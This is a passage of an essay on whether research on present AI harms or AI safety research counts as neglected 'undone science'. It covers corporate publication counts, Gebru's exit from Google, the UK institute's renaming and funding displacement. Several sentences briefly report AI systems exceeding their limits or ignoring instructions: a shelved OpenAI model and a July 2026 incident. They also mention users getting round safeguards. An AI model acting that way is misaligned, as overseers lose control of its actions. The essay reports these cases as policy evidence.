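Translated into Hess's terms, the critics' argument is that research on present harms stays undone because of inequality, while AI safety has billionaires and chief executives on its side. On this account, AI systems do much of their harm to people with little power, who have no say in what gets studied. Research on that harm threatens the income companies already earn from their products, and researchers who do it anyway lose jobs or opportunities.

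An open letter on the website of Free Press, an American group that campaigns on media and technology policy, makes this comparison explicitly. Its signatories write that AI systems have discriminated against them, that technology companies have tried to silence them, and that they have lost professional opportunities because of their views. They complain that consultations on new technology still marginalise them because they discuss "real and present danger and not science fiction", while former technology executives become activists after profiting from the systems they built.

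Gebru and Torres make a broader attack in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. According to DAIR's summary, they trace the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, and argue that the people pursuing it harm marginalised groups while using the language of "safety". TESCREAL is an acronym for a list of ideologies that includes transhumanism and effective altruism. TIME reports that they think these ideologies lead followers to tolerate inequality and poverty for a slightly better chance of creating AI safely.

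This argument is mainly about motives and can't show which research is missing. It also fits some supporters of AI safety much better than others, since people who march against building superintelligence don't share the goal that Gebru and Torres criticise.

The AI Now Institute also criticises some research on present harms. It argues that the best-known accounts of AI risk concern either extinction or a technical idea of bias, and that both are often remote from people's material lives. It would prefer campaigners to focus on data centres, cuts to public services, and companies that use AI to set prices and wages. Someone who accepts this could think that research on delivery drivers' pay is missing, even though research on biased software is plentiful.

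### People with little power

Many of the people AI harms have little power. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, cites work by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks on automated social services and on hiring software that discriminates against women and racial minorities. Such systems can do harm even when they work as their owners intended. A jobseeker rejected by hiring software may never find out why, let alone be able to commission a study of the software.

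One of AI Now's examples closely resembles Norco. In Memphis, Tennessee, a local group opposes pollution from a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built near historically Black neighbourhoods, where residents already face higher risks of cancer and asthma. Musk was also an early large donor to AI safety research.

DAIR tries to help people in this position much as the non-profits in Louisiana did. Its *Research philosophy* describes giving historically marginalised groups data they can use to press for change. In one project, Raesetje Sefala, Gebru and two colleagues used computer vision and satellite images to study the effects of apartheid in South Africa. AI was the tool in that study rather than the cause of the harm, but the researchers produced evidence about people who had little influence over what others studied.

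Other people with complaints about AI are much better placed to press them. Strauss and colleagues counted nearly 30 copyright lawsuits against AI developers by 2025, and copyright owners include newspapers and film studios that can afford good lawyers. Local campaigns can also succeed. AI Now reports that community activism led to pauses in data centre construction in the Netherlands and Chile.

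The people who ask for the research often don't suffer the harm themselves. AI Now acknowledges that expertise on AI circulates mostly among elites and in cities. Critics can therefore misjudge what the people they speak for want to know. This doesn't disqualify the claim, because the engineers who helped in Norco were outsiders too.

### What companies leave out

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* provides some of the most detailed evidence of a gap. Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of generative AI papers for words related to eight areas where deployed systems could do serious harm. They divided the credit for each paper according to where its authors worked, so OpenAI got half the credit for a four-author paper if two of the authors worked there.

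| Area | University papers | Company papers | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including made-up answers | 28 | 24 | 46% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 32% |
| Behaviour, including persuasion and addiction | 16 | 6 | 27% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 24% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 20% |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 13% |
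| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 | 30% |

These counts partly support the view that companies avoid research that could cost them money. Companies did far more than their usual share of the research on accuracy, where a solution makes the product easier to sell, and far less than their usual share on misinformation. But their share of the research on behaviour was close to normal. That research covers flattery and persuasion, which one would expect companies to avoid studying if those features keep customers coming back. The behaviour category has only 22 papers, so a few more or fewer could easily change this result.

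Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction to chatbots or on relationships with them, although Character.AI already faced lawsuits over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Only four papers dealt with how companies moderate and filter what their systems produce.

The counts are too low in some ways and too high in others. They leave out most research on older kinds of AI, such as the face recognition and credit scoring systems behind many of the best-known complaints about discrimination. They also miss any paper that discusses a harm in different words. But they can include papers on medicine or finance that aren't about harm. The breakdown implies that only about two in five of the papers in these areas also counted as safety or reliability research. On that basis, these overlapping papers made up about 2% of all the papers, rather than the 4% for companies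 and 6% for universities that Strauss and colleagues emphasise.

*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024), by Nur Ahmed and colleagues, covers many more companies. Of 519 firms that published AI research, only 34.5% had published any responsible AI research, defined as the critical examination of AI's ethical, social and legal aspects. The companies' work also covered a narrower range of topics, and patents rarely cited responsible AI research.

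The low proportion of firms publishing this research is less damning than it sounds, since a small company with two papers on machine translation may have none on ethics simply because it publishes so little. But the leading AI firms also produced significantly less of this research than the leading universities. Patents are a poor measure of whether a company listens to its critics, because a finding that it should not sell a product gives it nothing to patent.

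The narrow range of topics is also worrying because a company can publish plenty of responsible AI research without studying the harms that matter most to its business. For example, it might publish a method for measuring bias in a language model but never study whether its chatbot makes lonely people lonelier.

Universities don't fill the gap, perhaps partly because they depend on companies. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) examined 100 papers from a major 2022 conference on language technology. Of these, 87 used a pretrained model, and companies had made nearly all of those models. Only three papers contributed to ethics.

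Aitken and colleagues say their results don't prove that companies have captured the field. Many researchers have used companies' models to expose the models' faults. Dependence on companies matters more in research on users. Anyone can test whether a model gives different medical advice to men and women, but only the company that runs a chatbot can see how millions of people's conversations with it change over a year.

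### What happens to the researchers

Gebru's departure from Google is the best-known case of a company apparently punishing someone for research on present harms. She co-led Google's AI ethics team and had written a paper with Bender and others about the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they learn from internet text. In late 2020 Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied with conditions and said she would agree a date to leave if Google did not meet them. Google told her it accepted her resignation immediately.

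Gebru says that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, said that she had resigned and that the paper fell short of the company's standards because it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Both accounts could be partly true, since the paper may have had gaps in its references and Google may also have objected to it for other reasons. But Google had published many papers with imperfect references, and disagreements about references rarely end with a researcher losing her job.

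The paper came out in 2021 and became one of the most cited criticisms of language models, so in this case Google failed to stop the research. The effect of Google's actions on other employees is harder to see. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. The scientists also had to consult policy and public relations staff on certain topics. A researcher who had watched Gebru leave would have had good reason to follow the instruction about tone.

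OpenAI had a similar dispute over research on jobs. Press reports in December 2025 described the company as increasingly reluctant to publish research on AI's potential harm to the economy. One of its economists, Tom Cunningham, had left, and told colleagues that the team was under pressure to act as an advocate for the company. OpenAI defended the team's work as rigorous. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. This is a reasonable aim for a company, but it could also delay the publication of bad news until there is a solution to announce with it.

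Governments can penalise researchers too. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic research, began cancelling grants on subjects including misinformation and diversity. The month before, the National Institute of Standards and Technology had removed references to AI fairness from its instructions to scientists working with the government's AI Safety Institute, and asked them to reduce "ideological bias" instead.

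This is the clearest evidence that an agenda-setter deliberately stopped research related to present harms, but the agenda-setter was a government with political objections rather than a company protecting its income. The new instructions also removed references to AI safety.

Researchers who study present harms are therefore not the only ones who face penalties. The agreements that put departing OpenAI employees' shares at risk applied to safety researchers too. The critics may still be right that people who study discrimination are penalized more often or more severely, but a few famous cases and the testimony of people who signed a letter aren't enough to establish that. A fair comparison would require following researchers in both fields over many years, including those who quietly changed subject.

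### Posts, laws and patrons

Research on present harms also has supporters that the theory would not predict. Universities employ professors to do it, and the field has its own conference, FAccT. The Ford and MacArthur foundations belong to the coalition that promised $500 million to give people more say over AI, and both helped to fund DAIR when it began. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, all built on business fortunes, paid for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. Such donors are rich, even if they give less than the donors to AI safety.

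Public money also supports it. Tollon and Vallor (2025), in *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, describe a British programme with £15.9 million for responsible AI between 2022 and 2028. The programme brings the arts and humanities into the field, and its partners include the BBC.

The field has had powerful political allies too. In 2022 the White House published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* that treated discrimination as a safety issue. At an international AI safety summit the following year, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it was not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with a faked explicit photograph. Wang reads this as a challenge to the summit's main focus on extreme risks. But the federal changes of 2025 show how quickly such support can disappear.

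Laws also cover several present harms. The European Union's AI Act regulates uses it classes as high-risk. When the Act was still a draft, Gebru complained that it had loopholes, especially for general-purpose models. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review. A law can create demand for research, since companies need to know how to comply and regulators need to know how to check, but much of that demand will come later than planned.

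Some employees of technology companies support research on present harms. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, compared the published AI principles of more than 8,700 firms with the firms' job advertisements, papers and patents. They argue that AI scientists strongly support responsible practices, and that firms adopt principles to attract them. But publishing principles takes much less work than doing research, and a firm can publish them without giving anyone time to study whether it follows them.

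Many of the field's academics have also received company money. Abdalla and Abdalla studied computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto who held permanent or tenure-track research posts and had published at least one paper on the ethics or social impact of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. They searched these researchers' websites and CVs for ties to large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 33 researchers whose funding they could determine, 32 had some financial tie to these companies, and 19 (58%) had received a grant or award directly from one of them.

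The last figure counts even an internship or a scholarship from decades earlier as a tie, and the 33 people exclude 16 others whose records were unclear. If none of those 16 had any tie, the proportions would fall to 39% with direct funding and 65% with a tie of any kind. Direct funding was just as common (58%) among AI researchers in general at the same universities. Companies seem to have funded these people because they fund computer scientists who work on AI, not necessarily because they wanted to influence ethics.

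Conference sponsorship was just as widespread. Google sponsored FAccT in each of its first three years, and Microsoft and Facebook each sponsored it twice. Amazon and the National Science Foundation together paid for a $20 million programme on fairness in AI.

These facts make it hard to say that research on present harms lacks supporters, but it may still be undone, because a funder can pay for one version of a subject and neglect another. Abdalla and Abdalla compare the companies with the tobacco industry, whose Council for Tobacco Research boasted in 1986 of having given more than $130 million to independent scientists. Most of the money went to research unrelated to the effects of smoking. Some went to studies that looked for other causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

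The comparison with tobacco companies is deliberately provocative, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove that technology companies mean to influence academics. Court cases forced the tobacco companies to release their internal documents, but nobody has seen the equivalent from Google or Microsoft. Abdalla and Abdalla think the technology companies' money distorts research whether or not anyone intends it to. Their main example is fairness, which many computer scientists treat as a mathematical property of an algorithm. A company can fix an algorithm and keep selling it, but not if a study concludes that nobody should use the product to decide who gets welfare payments.

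AI Now's complaint about technical accounts of bias could therefore be right despite all the money and posts in the field. Work that suits companies may be well funded, leaving work that threatens them short of money. Breast cancer research was also well funded, yet work on environmental causes remained marginal.

### Chlorine and undoable science

Which research looks missing also depends on who has to prove what. Jeff Howard, who co-wrote the 2010 paper on undone science, shows this with a dispute about chlorine. He interviewed 27 people, including regulators, campaigners and industrial chemists in the United States and Canada, and read material from both sides.

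In the early 1990s, Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, a US-Canadian advisory body, wanted industry to phase out most uses of chlorine. They pointed to the record of chlorinated chemicals such as the pesticide DDT and argued that governments should presume the whole class dangerous. Under their proposal, companies could then make a case for particular chemicals that were both essential and safe. Regulators and the chemical industry instead judged each chemical separately and restricted it only if someone proved it harmful.

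As Frickel and colleagues describe it, each view led to different research priorities. If the public has to prove harm, scientists should test suspicious chemicals one at a time while industry keeps developing chlorine products. If industry has to prove safety, it should look for alternatives to chlorine. Research on alternatives was possible, but it had little money and few trained chemists. An industry supporter dismissed the idea as an attempt to return to "a pre-industrial Eden".

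There were tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of chlorinated chemicals, including by-products and breakdown products, and no government had the money or methods to test them all. Howard calls such testing "undoable science". Asking for more testing can backfire, because every new study supports the assumption that regulators should wait for proof about each chemical, which will never come for most of them.

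Greenpeace and the Commission stopped promoting their proposal in the mid-1990s. A 2001 treaty banned or restricted twelve dangerous pollutants, all of them chlorinated, but governments had assessed each one separately.

Gebru's view of AI is similar to Greenpeace's view of chlorine. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, she defended making companies show that their products do no harm, and asked why technology should be exempt when the makers of food, toys, cars and medicine have to warn people of dangers. On this view, the missing research on hiring software is the company's own evidence that it is fair. If the system instead waits for victims to complain, the missing research is a study showing discrimination, which an unpaid jobseeker or a small charity has to fund.

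The proposed ban on superintelligence would also put the burden of proof on companies. Its supporters and Gebru disagree mainly about which harm companies should have to rule out. Wang shows how much this matters by comparing the White House blueprint with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill mostly about mass casualties and huge financial losses. An AI model could satisfy either one and fail the other, so meeting each would require research that meeting the other wouldn't.

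Gebru and Torres also raise a problem that resembles Howard's undoable science. In the abstract of *The TESCREAL Bundle* (reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society), they argue that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system built for a specific purpose, but that nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. If they are right, asking for more research on AGI safety could backfire too, by suggesting that it is acceptable for companies to keep building AGI while they wait for an assurance that no experiment could give.

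This is a serious objection to any promise that enough research will make AGI safe, but it is less persuasive against AI safety research in general, because a test can reveal one danger without ruling out every other. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it sometimes exceeded its limits, just as tests of individual chemicals eventually led to restrictions on twelve of them.

The same difficulty affects research on present harms. People use a general-purpose chatbot for medical questions, homework, companionship and thousands of other things, and its answers vary with the wording and the situation. No audit could show that the chatbot is harmless in every use. Researchers can study one harm in one group of users, but they usually need the company's records to do so.

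Strauss and colleagues propose a way to get those records. Companies would share protected data from high-risk systems with approved researchers, auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. The law would protect companies and researchers who took part in good faith. Strauss and colleagues think existing software could do most of this. If so, much of the research on present harms resembles the search for alternatives to chlorine more than the testing of every chemical, because it could be done but the organisations able to make it possible have little reason to do so.

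### Can both fields be undone?

Research on present harms and AI safety research can both be undone science under the definition, though critics could conclude that only research on present harms qualifies. Frickel and colleagues describe many groups struggling over research agendas at once, each with its own list of neglected topics. For example, research into air pollution in Norco was no less undone because breast cancer campaigners also wanted research that nobody was funding.

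The word "truly" would be justified if only one field had a real gap, but both have well-supported topics alongside neglected ones. In AI safety, interpretability attracts much research, while companies have reasons to avoid experiments that could alarm their customers. In research on present harms, measuring bias in a model is an established academic speciality, while Strauss and colleagues found no research on chatbot addiction. Comparing individual topics can show which are more neglected, since a comparison of whole fields mostly shows which has the larger budget.

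The critics have a stronger case about the people at risk. A jobseeker in a dispute with an employer's software, or a family living next to a data centre, has much less influence over research than Dario Amodei or Dustin Moskovitz. The critics are also right that evidence of harm from products already on sale can immediately threaten a company's income. But that may not make the research harder to get done than a study that might stop the next model, because AI companies also depend on investors who expect the next model to earn far more.

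The two fields also need some of the same missing evidence. Strauss and colleagues say researchers could search company records for biased answers, addictive patterns, and early signs that users had found potentially catastrophic ways around a model's safeguards. When a company refuses to share those records, both kinds of research go undone.

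## Whether attention to extreme risks takes from present harms

Some critics also say that AI safety's warnings about extinction draw attention, money and talent away from the harm AI already does. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had made the same complaint before ChatGPT was released.

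The complaint combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| What extreme risks might displace | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Public concern | People worry less about present harms after reading about extreme ones |
| Policy attention | A government drops work on present harms because of arguments about extreme risks |
| Researchers | People leave research on present harms, or never start it, to work on AI safety |
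| Research money | A funder cuts grants for present harms to pay for AI safety |

One of these can be true without the others. For example, a foundation could move its grants while the public kept worrying about the same things.

All four are claims about causes, which makes them hard to prove. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which then distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investors and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. Hype and fear would then rise together even if neither caused the other.

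### Public concern

The best evidence is about public concern, and it mostly goes against the critics. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

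Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in style. Everyone then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how serious each outcome would be.

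Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, though this effect was weaker in the third experiment. Regardless of which headlines they read, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

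One result points the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The third experiment, meant to check such results, found no drop, but it included no Britons, so it can't rule out an effect in Britain.

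These experiments tested the effects of a few minutes of reading, whereas the critics are worried about years of news coverage. More seriously, the main results come from separate ratings, and a person can rate every risk highly. But a legislature has limited time for debate, and a foundation that spends more on one programme has less for the others. Readers' concern after one set of headlines is therefore weak evidence about a legislature's agenda or a funder's budget. Hoes made a suitably modest claim when the University of Zurich announced the results, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

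Warnings of extinction also probably don't move the public enough to take attention from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that want more public engagement with AI policy, write that such warnings have not produced sustained mobilisation. In the evidence they review, concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

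### A change of name in London

People can worry about more harms than policymakers can attend to, and the UK government has publicly excluded one present harm from an institute's work. When it launched its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it promised research on "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), named four areas for early testing. One was loss of control, and another was the effect of AI on society, including privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

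In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on serious security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

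Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on". This is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which listed discrimination among the subjects for early tests, but planning those tests doesn't show that the institute ran many of them. If Kyle was right, the announcement may have ended very little research, though it also made the institute less likely to do more.

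He said his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, citing the Fairness Innovation Challenge as an example. According to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), the scheme gave just over £465,000 to four projects and ended in March 2025, a month after he cited it. The institute's alignment programme, described earlier, is almost sixty times larger.

The scheme showed that a small sum can achieve a lot. In one project, two companies created CVs and asked language models to rank them for four jobs. The CVs were nearly identical except for the names, which suggested different ethnic groups and sexes. The models showed racial and gender bias, but its direction depended on the job. One model tended to prefer women for a human resources job and men for a software engineering job. The companies then built a free tool for testing other recruitment software.

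Government work on fairness continued after the scheme ended. *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (Tennison, 2026) describes a panel that advises public bodies on using AI responsibly, which includes treating people equitably. But the panel is a pilot, and its job is to give advice rather than commission research.

### Who dropped bias?

The official reasons for the new name were national security and economic growth. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Politics at the time may have mattered too. Fortune (2025) compared Kyle's announcement with an American push for a less risk-averse approach to AI.

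Critics of the decision also worried that the government was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'", The Independent reported in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. AI Now, which has long objected to the focus on extinction, said the government was turning its attention to the use of advanced AI in defence.

People who warn about extreme risks had some reason to welcome the change. Kyle told Parliament that dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, so the institute kept its interest in loss of control. The government announced an agreement with Anthropic the same day, and its press release quoted Dario Amodei saying the company would keep working closely with the institute. This shows that Anthropic had good relations with the government, but there is no public evidence that Amodei or anyone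 else in AI safety asked the government to drop bias from the institute's work.

The government also did not simply shift its attention from present harms to future ones, since criminals already use AI for fraud and to make images of child sexual abuse. A House of Lords committee had earlier warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* lists cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation, terrorist content and disinformation among the near-term security risks the committee identified. A minister who followed the committee's advice could have chosen priorities much like Kyle's, with no mention of discrimination.

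Warnings about catastrophe could still have had an indirect effect by making bias look minor in comparison. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. This is plausible, but showing that it happened in Britain would require evidence such as internal papers in which officials gave extreme risks as their reason for excluding bias. The public evidence suggests that the government excluded bias for its own reasons.

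### One law for both

Governments can also address both kinds of harm together. The British institute's remit covered both for more than a year. In the United States, as Wang notes, Executive Order 14110 put civil rights, labour disruption and biological weapons under the heading of safety. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough that groups with different aims can cooperate on it without agreeing what it means. This vagueness helps build a coalition, but also makes it easy for a new government to keep the word and drop part of what it covered, or to change the word, as Kyle did.

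British legislators again asked for a combined approach in September 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* calls for one AI law and one regulator. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* summarises the risks in the committee's report, which range from discrimination and privacy to systems that ignore instructions. The committee used OpenAI's security incident of July 2026 as an example of a system ignoring instructions. This accident, which alarmed people about losing control of AI, became part of the case for a law that would also protect jobseekers.

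Ministers have so far focused more on control. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, then announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and proposed four principles for an international agreement. The principles, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and public confidence that AI is used for good, but do not mention discrimination.

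If the new committee takes up these principles and sets the proposed law aside, the critics will have a better example than the name change. But the government might have rejected the law anyway because it disliked regulation.

### Separate researchers

The claim about researchers often rests on how separate the fields of AI safety and AI ethics are. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured this in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

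Among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers, about 83% of collaborations were between people on the same side. If people in two fields of similar size chose their co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%.

The divide is therefore real, but less deep than it looks from the 83% figure. About half of these authors had keywords from both fields in their papers. Roytburg and Miller also traced chains of co-authors, in which each person has written with the next. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, against 21.5% expected by chance. They connected only 15% of pairs of ethics authors, so by this measure ethics authors were connected to each other less often than to safety authors.

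Even a complete separation would not show displacement. Astronomers and marine biologists rarely write papers together, but that doesn't mean astronomy is taking people from marine biology. Displacement could also make the two AI fields look closer than they are. Someone who wrote about biased software until 2022 and about alignment afterwards would clearly have switched fields, yet this method would treat her mixed record as a link between them. Better evidence would come from following careers over time, or from asking students who chose AI safety what they would otherwise have studied.

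The two fields may share more topics than authors. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as software that misclassifies distorted images. The next largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, which included violations of privacy and systems whose workings nobody could explain. The smallest group covered undesirable behaviour and included the few papers directly about extinction. *AI Safety for Everyone* concludes that most of this research deals with practical problems in current systems.

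Much of this overlap comes from a broad definition. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers on AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", which brings in a lot of ordinary engineering. They acknowledge leaving out web forums and most preprints, and their search ended in November 2023, before most of the field's recent growth. Research on distorted images isn't really research on present harms unless it also examines whom the errors hurt.

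Some work serves both AI safety and research on present harms. An auditor could use interpretability methods to check whether a model relies on race when it ranks job applicants, and a safety researcher could use the same methods to look for signs of deception. Developing these methods doesn't take anything from either field.

### Two donors

The claim about money has the least evidence. No public record shows a funder taking grants away from research on present harms to pay for AI safety. The American cancellations described earlier are not examples of this, because the government made them over political objections to the research, not to free money for AI safety. The end of the British fairness scheme is not an example either, since nothing shows that its funding would have continued, or that the money went to alignment instead.

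The closest example of displacement may be the big companies, mentioned earlier, that reportedly cut teams working on present harms while investing in AI safety. If a manager closed one team to pay for the other, safety research displaced work on present harms. But a company that wanted to save money might have closed the team anyway, and capabilities research competes for the same budget and gets far more of it.

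Funders could also have displaced research on present harms without cancelling anything, by giving to AI safety instead of funding something new. Suppose Anna and Ben each give $10 million to alignment research after reading about extinction. Anna was about to fund studies of biased hiring software, so research on present harms loses $10 million. It loses nothing from Ben's gift, because he would have bought malaria nets. The public record shows two identical grants, and only Anna and Ben know what they would otherwise have funded.

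The main donors to AI safety may be more like Ben. Many have ties to effective altruism, so AI safety may have taken more money from malaria charities than from research on present harms. This is a guess about what the donors would otherwise have funded, and even a few donors like Anna could matter. Coefficient Giving expects to commit $1 billion or more to AI safety in 2026. If a tenth of that would otherwise have gone to work on present harms, the loss would be at least $100 million, about what Humanity AI has promised per year on average.

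Funding for both AI safety and work on present harms has grown, but this doesn't show whether one takes from the other, because grants for work on present harms might have grown faster without competition from AI safety. A foundation with a fixed technology budget could provide better evidence by publishing what it cut and which proposals it turned down in the year it began to fund AI safety.

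## Whether powerful backers put AI safety outside the concept

AI companies have reasons to leave some safety research undone, but many of the people who complain about the gaps are rich, well paid or in charge of those companies. Whether research that a billionaire asks for can be undone science depends on how much power the definition allows the people asking for it to have.

The founding texts allow three readings. The subordinate-group reading requires the claimant to belong to a group with little power in society, as the residents beside Shell's plant in Norco did. The weaker-party reading requires only that the claimant have less power than the agenda-setter over the research in dispute, so a well-paid professor could qualify in a dispute with a chemical company. On the absence reading, the claimant's position doesn't matter, as long as research is systematically missing and the agenda-setters'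 interests explain why.

### How much power a claimant may have

Hess provides the best evidence for the subordinate-group reading. He traces undone science to "relations of inequality", and on his web page he describes claims by people in "subordinate positions in the social structure". Dustin Moskovitz and Dario Amodei clearly don't hold such positions.

Hess's list of subordinate groups can include rich people, though. It covers patients, users and non-governmental organisations. A banker with cancer is a patient, and some non-governmental organisations have large budgets. These groups lack a say over what scientists and regulators do, and rich people can lack that too. Hess then defines undone science as the "systematic underfunding" of research with potential public benefit, without mentioning the social position of the people calling for the research.

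A danger to everybody fits the concept of undone science, because Frickel and colleagues mention damage to "the general society and environment" as well as to "historically disempowered groups". But their passage is about who suffers from an elite's policies rather than who complains about them, so it doesn't settle whether the complaint can come from a billionaire.

The International Joint Commission, which wanted to phase out most uses of chlorine, is better evidence. The American and Canadian governments created it and appoint its members, so it is hardly subordinate. Yet Frickel and colleagues call it "prominent but marginalized" and group it with Greenpeace against the chemical industry and its regulators. The Commission had prestige but could only give advice. Its case fits the weaker-party reading and is hard to reconcile with the subordinate-group reading.

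Hess's counterpublics also include business people. The publisher's description of his 2016 book lists entrepreneurs among their members, and his web page extends the idea of a mobilised public to doctors, engineers and inventors. The founder of a solar power company may be rich but still have much less influence over energy research than the utilities she competes with.

Other examples in this literature also had rich allies. Frickel and colleagues count Marx's critique of economics as an early exploration of undone science. They don't mention Friedrich Engels, who helped write the critique and supported Marx with money from his family's cotton business. Raza takes another example from Hess's book, the supermarket chain Iceland Foods, which took advantage of public pressure by selling alternatives to genetically modified food. Frickel and colleagues mention this kind of division among elites.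 But Iceland was responding to a consumer campaign, so the example shows only that a company can help a claimant, not that it can be one.

The absence reading has some support too. Jeff Howard, who studied the chlorine dispute, proposes that important undone science can remain "implicit and unarticulated" until somebody challenges mainstream science. If so, it can exist before anyone calls for it. The abstract of the 2022 edition of *Undone science and social movements* similarly applies the concept to whole research fields and treats social movements as one area where it becomes visible. But *Undone Science and Smart Cities* defines undone science as something that emerges when people "mobilize in the public interest" and find little research to support their concerns. If nobody had looked for that research, its absence would be hard to distinguish from that of countless other studies nobody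 has done.

The weaker-party reading fits these texts best, because it includes the Commission and the entrepreneurs while keeping the conflict between challengers and elites. It also avoids an odd result of the subordinate-group reading. If a Memphis resident and a billionaire ask an AI company for the same missing study, that reading counts the study as undone science only when the resident asks, although the gap and its cause are identical. A defender of the subordinate-group reading could reply that the two would rarely ask for the same study. That is a good reason to look closely at what rich claimants want studied, but sometimes they will want the same thing as everyone else.

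Power here means control over what the research needs. Moskovitz can pay for almost any study that needs only money, but he can't make OpenAI hand over an unreleased model. Amodei can decide what Anthropic studies but not what OpenAI studies. Each can therefore be the weaker party in one dispute and set the agenda in another.

Raza criticises Hess for taking capitalism for granted, including its tendency to marginalise whatever is unprofitable. If Raza is right, there could be a harder case, in which a chief executive sincerely wants some research but can't pay for it without losing to competitors. The research would be systematically absent because of competition in general, rather than because of a stronger opponent who gains from the gap. Only the absence reading could easily cover this case.

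### What electricity companies conceded

Disputes over smart meters, many of which report a household's electricity use by radio, help show when an established organisation will accept a challenger's request. Hess (2014), in *Smart meters and public acceptance*, looked at the websites of 75 North American organisations that opposed the meters, 120 newspaper articles, and the official response in British Columbia and seven American states.

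The opponents weren't all powerless. They included people who believed the meters had made them ill, but also seven right-wing groups concerned about privacy and government intrusion and, in one state, a business organisation worried about cost. The newspapers mentioned health most often, in 94 of the 120 articles, compared with 38 for privacy.

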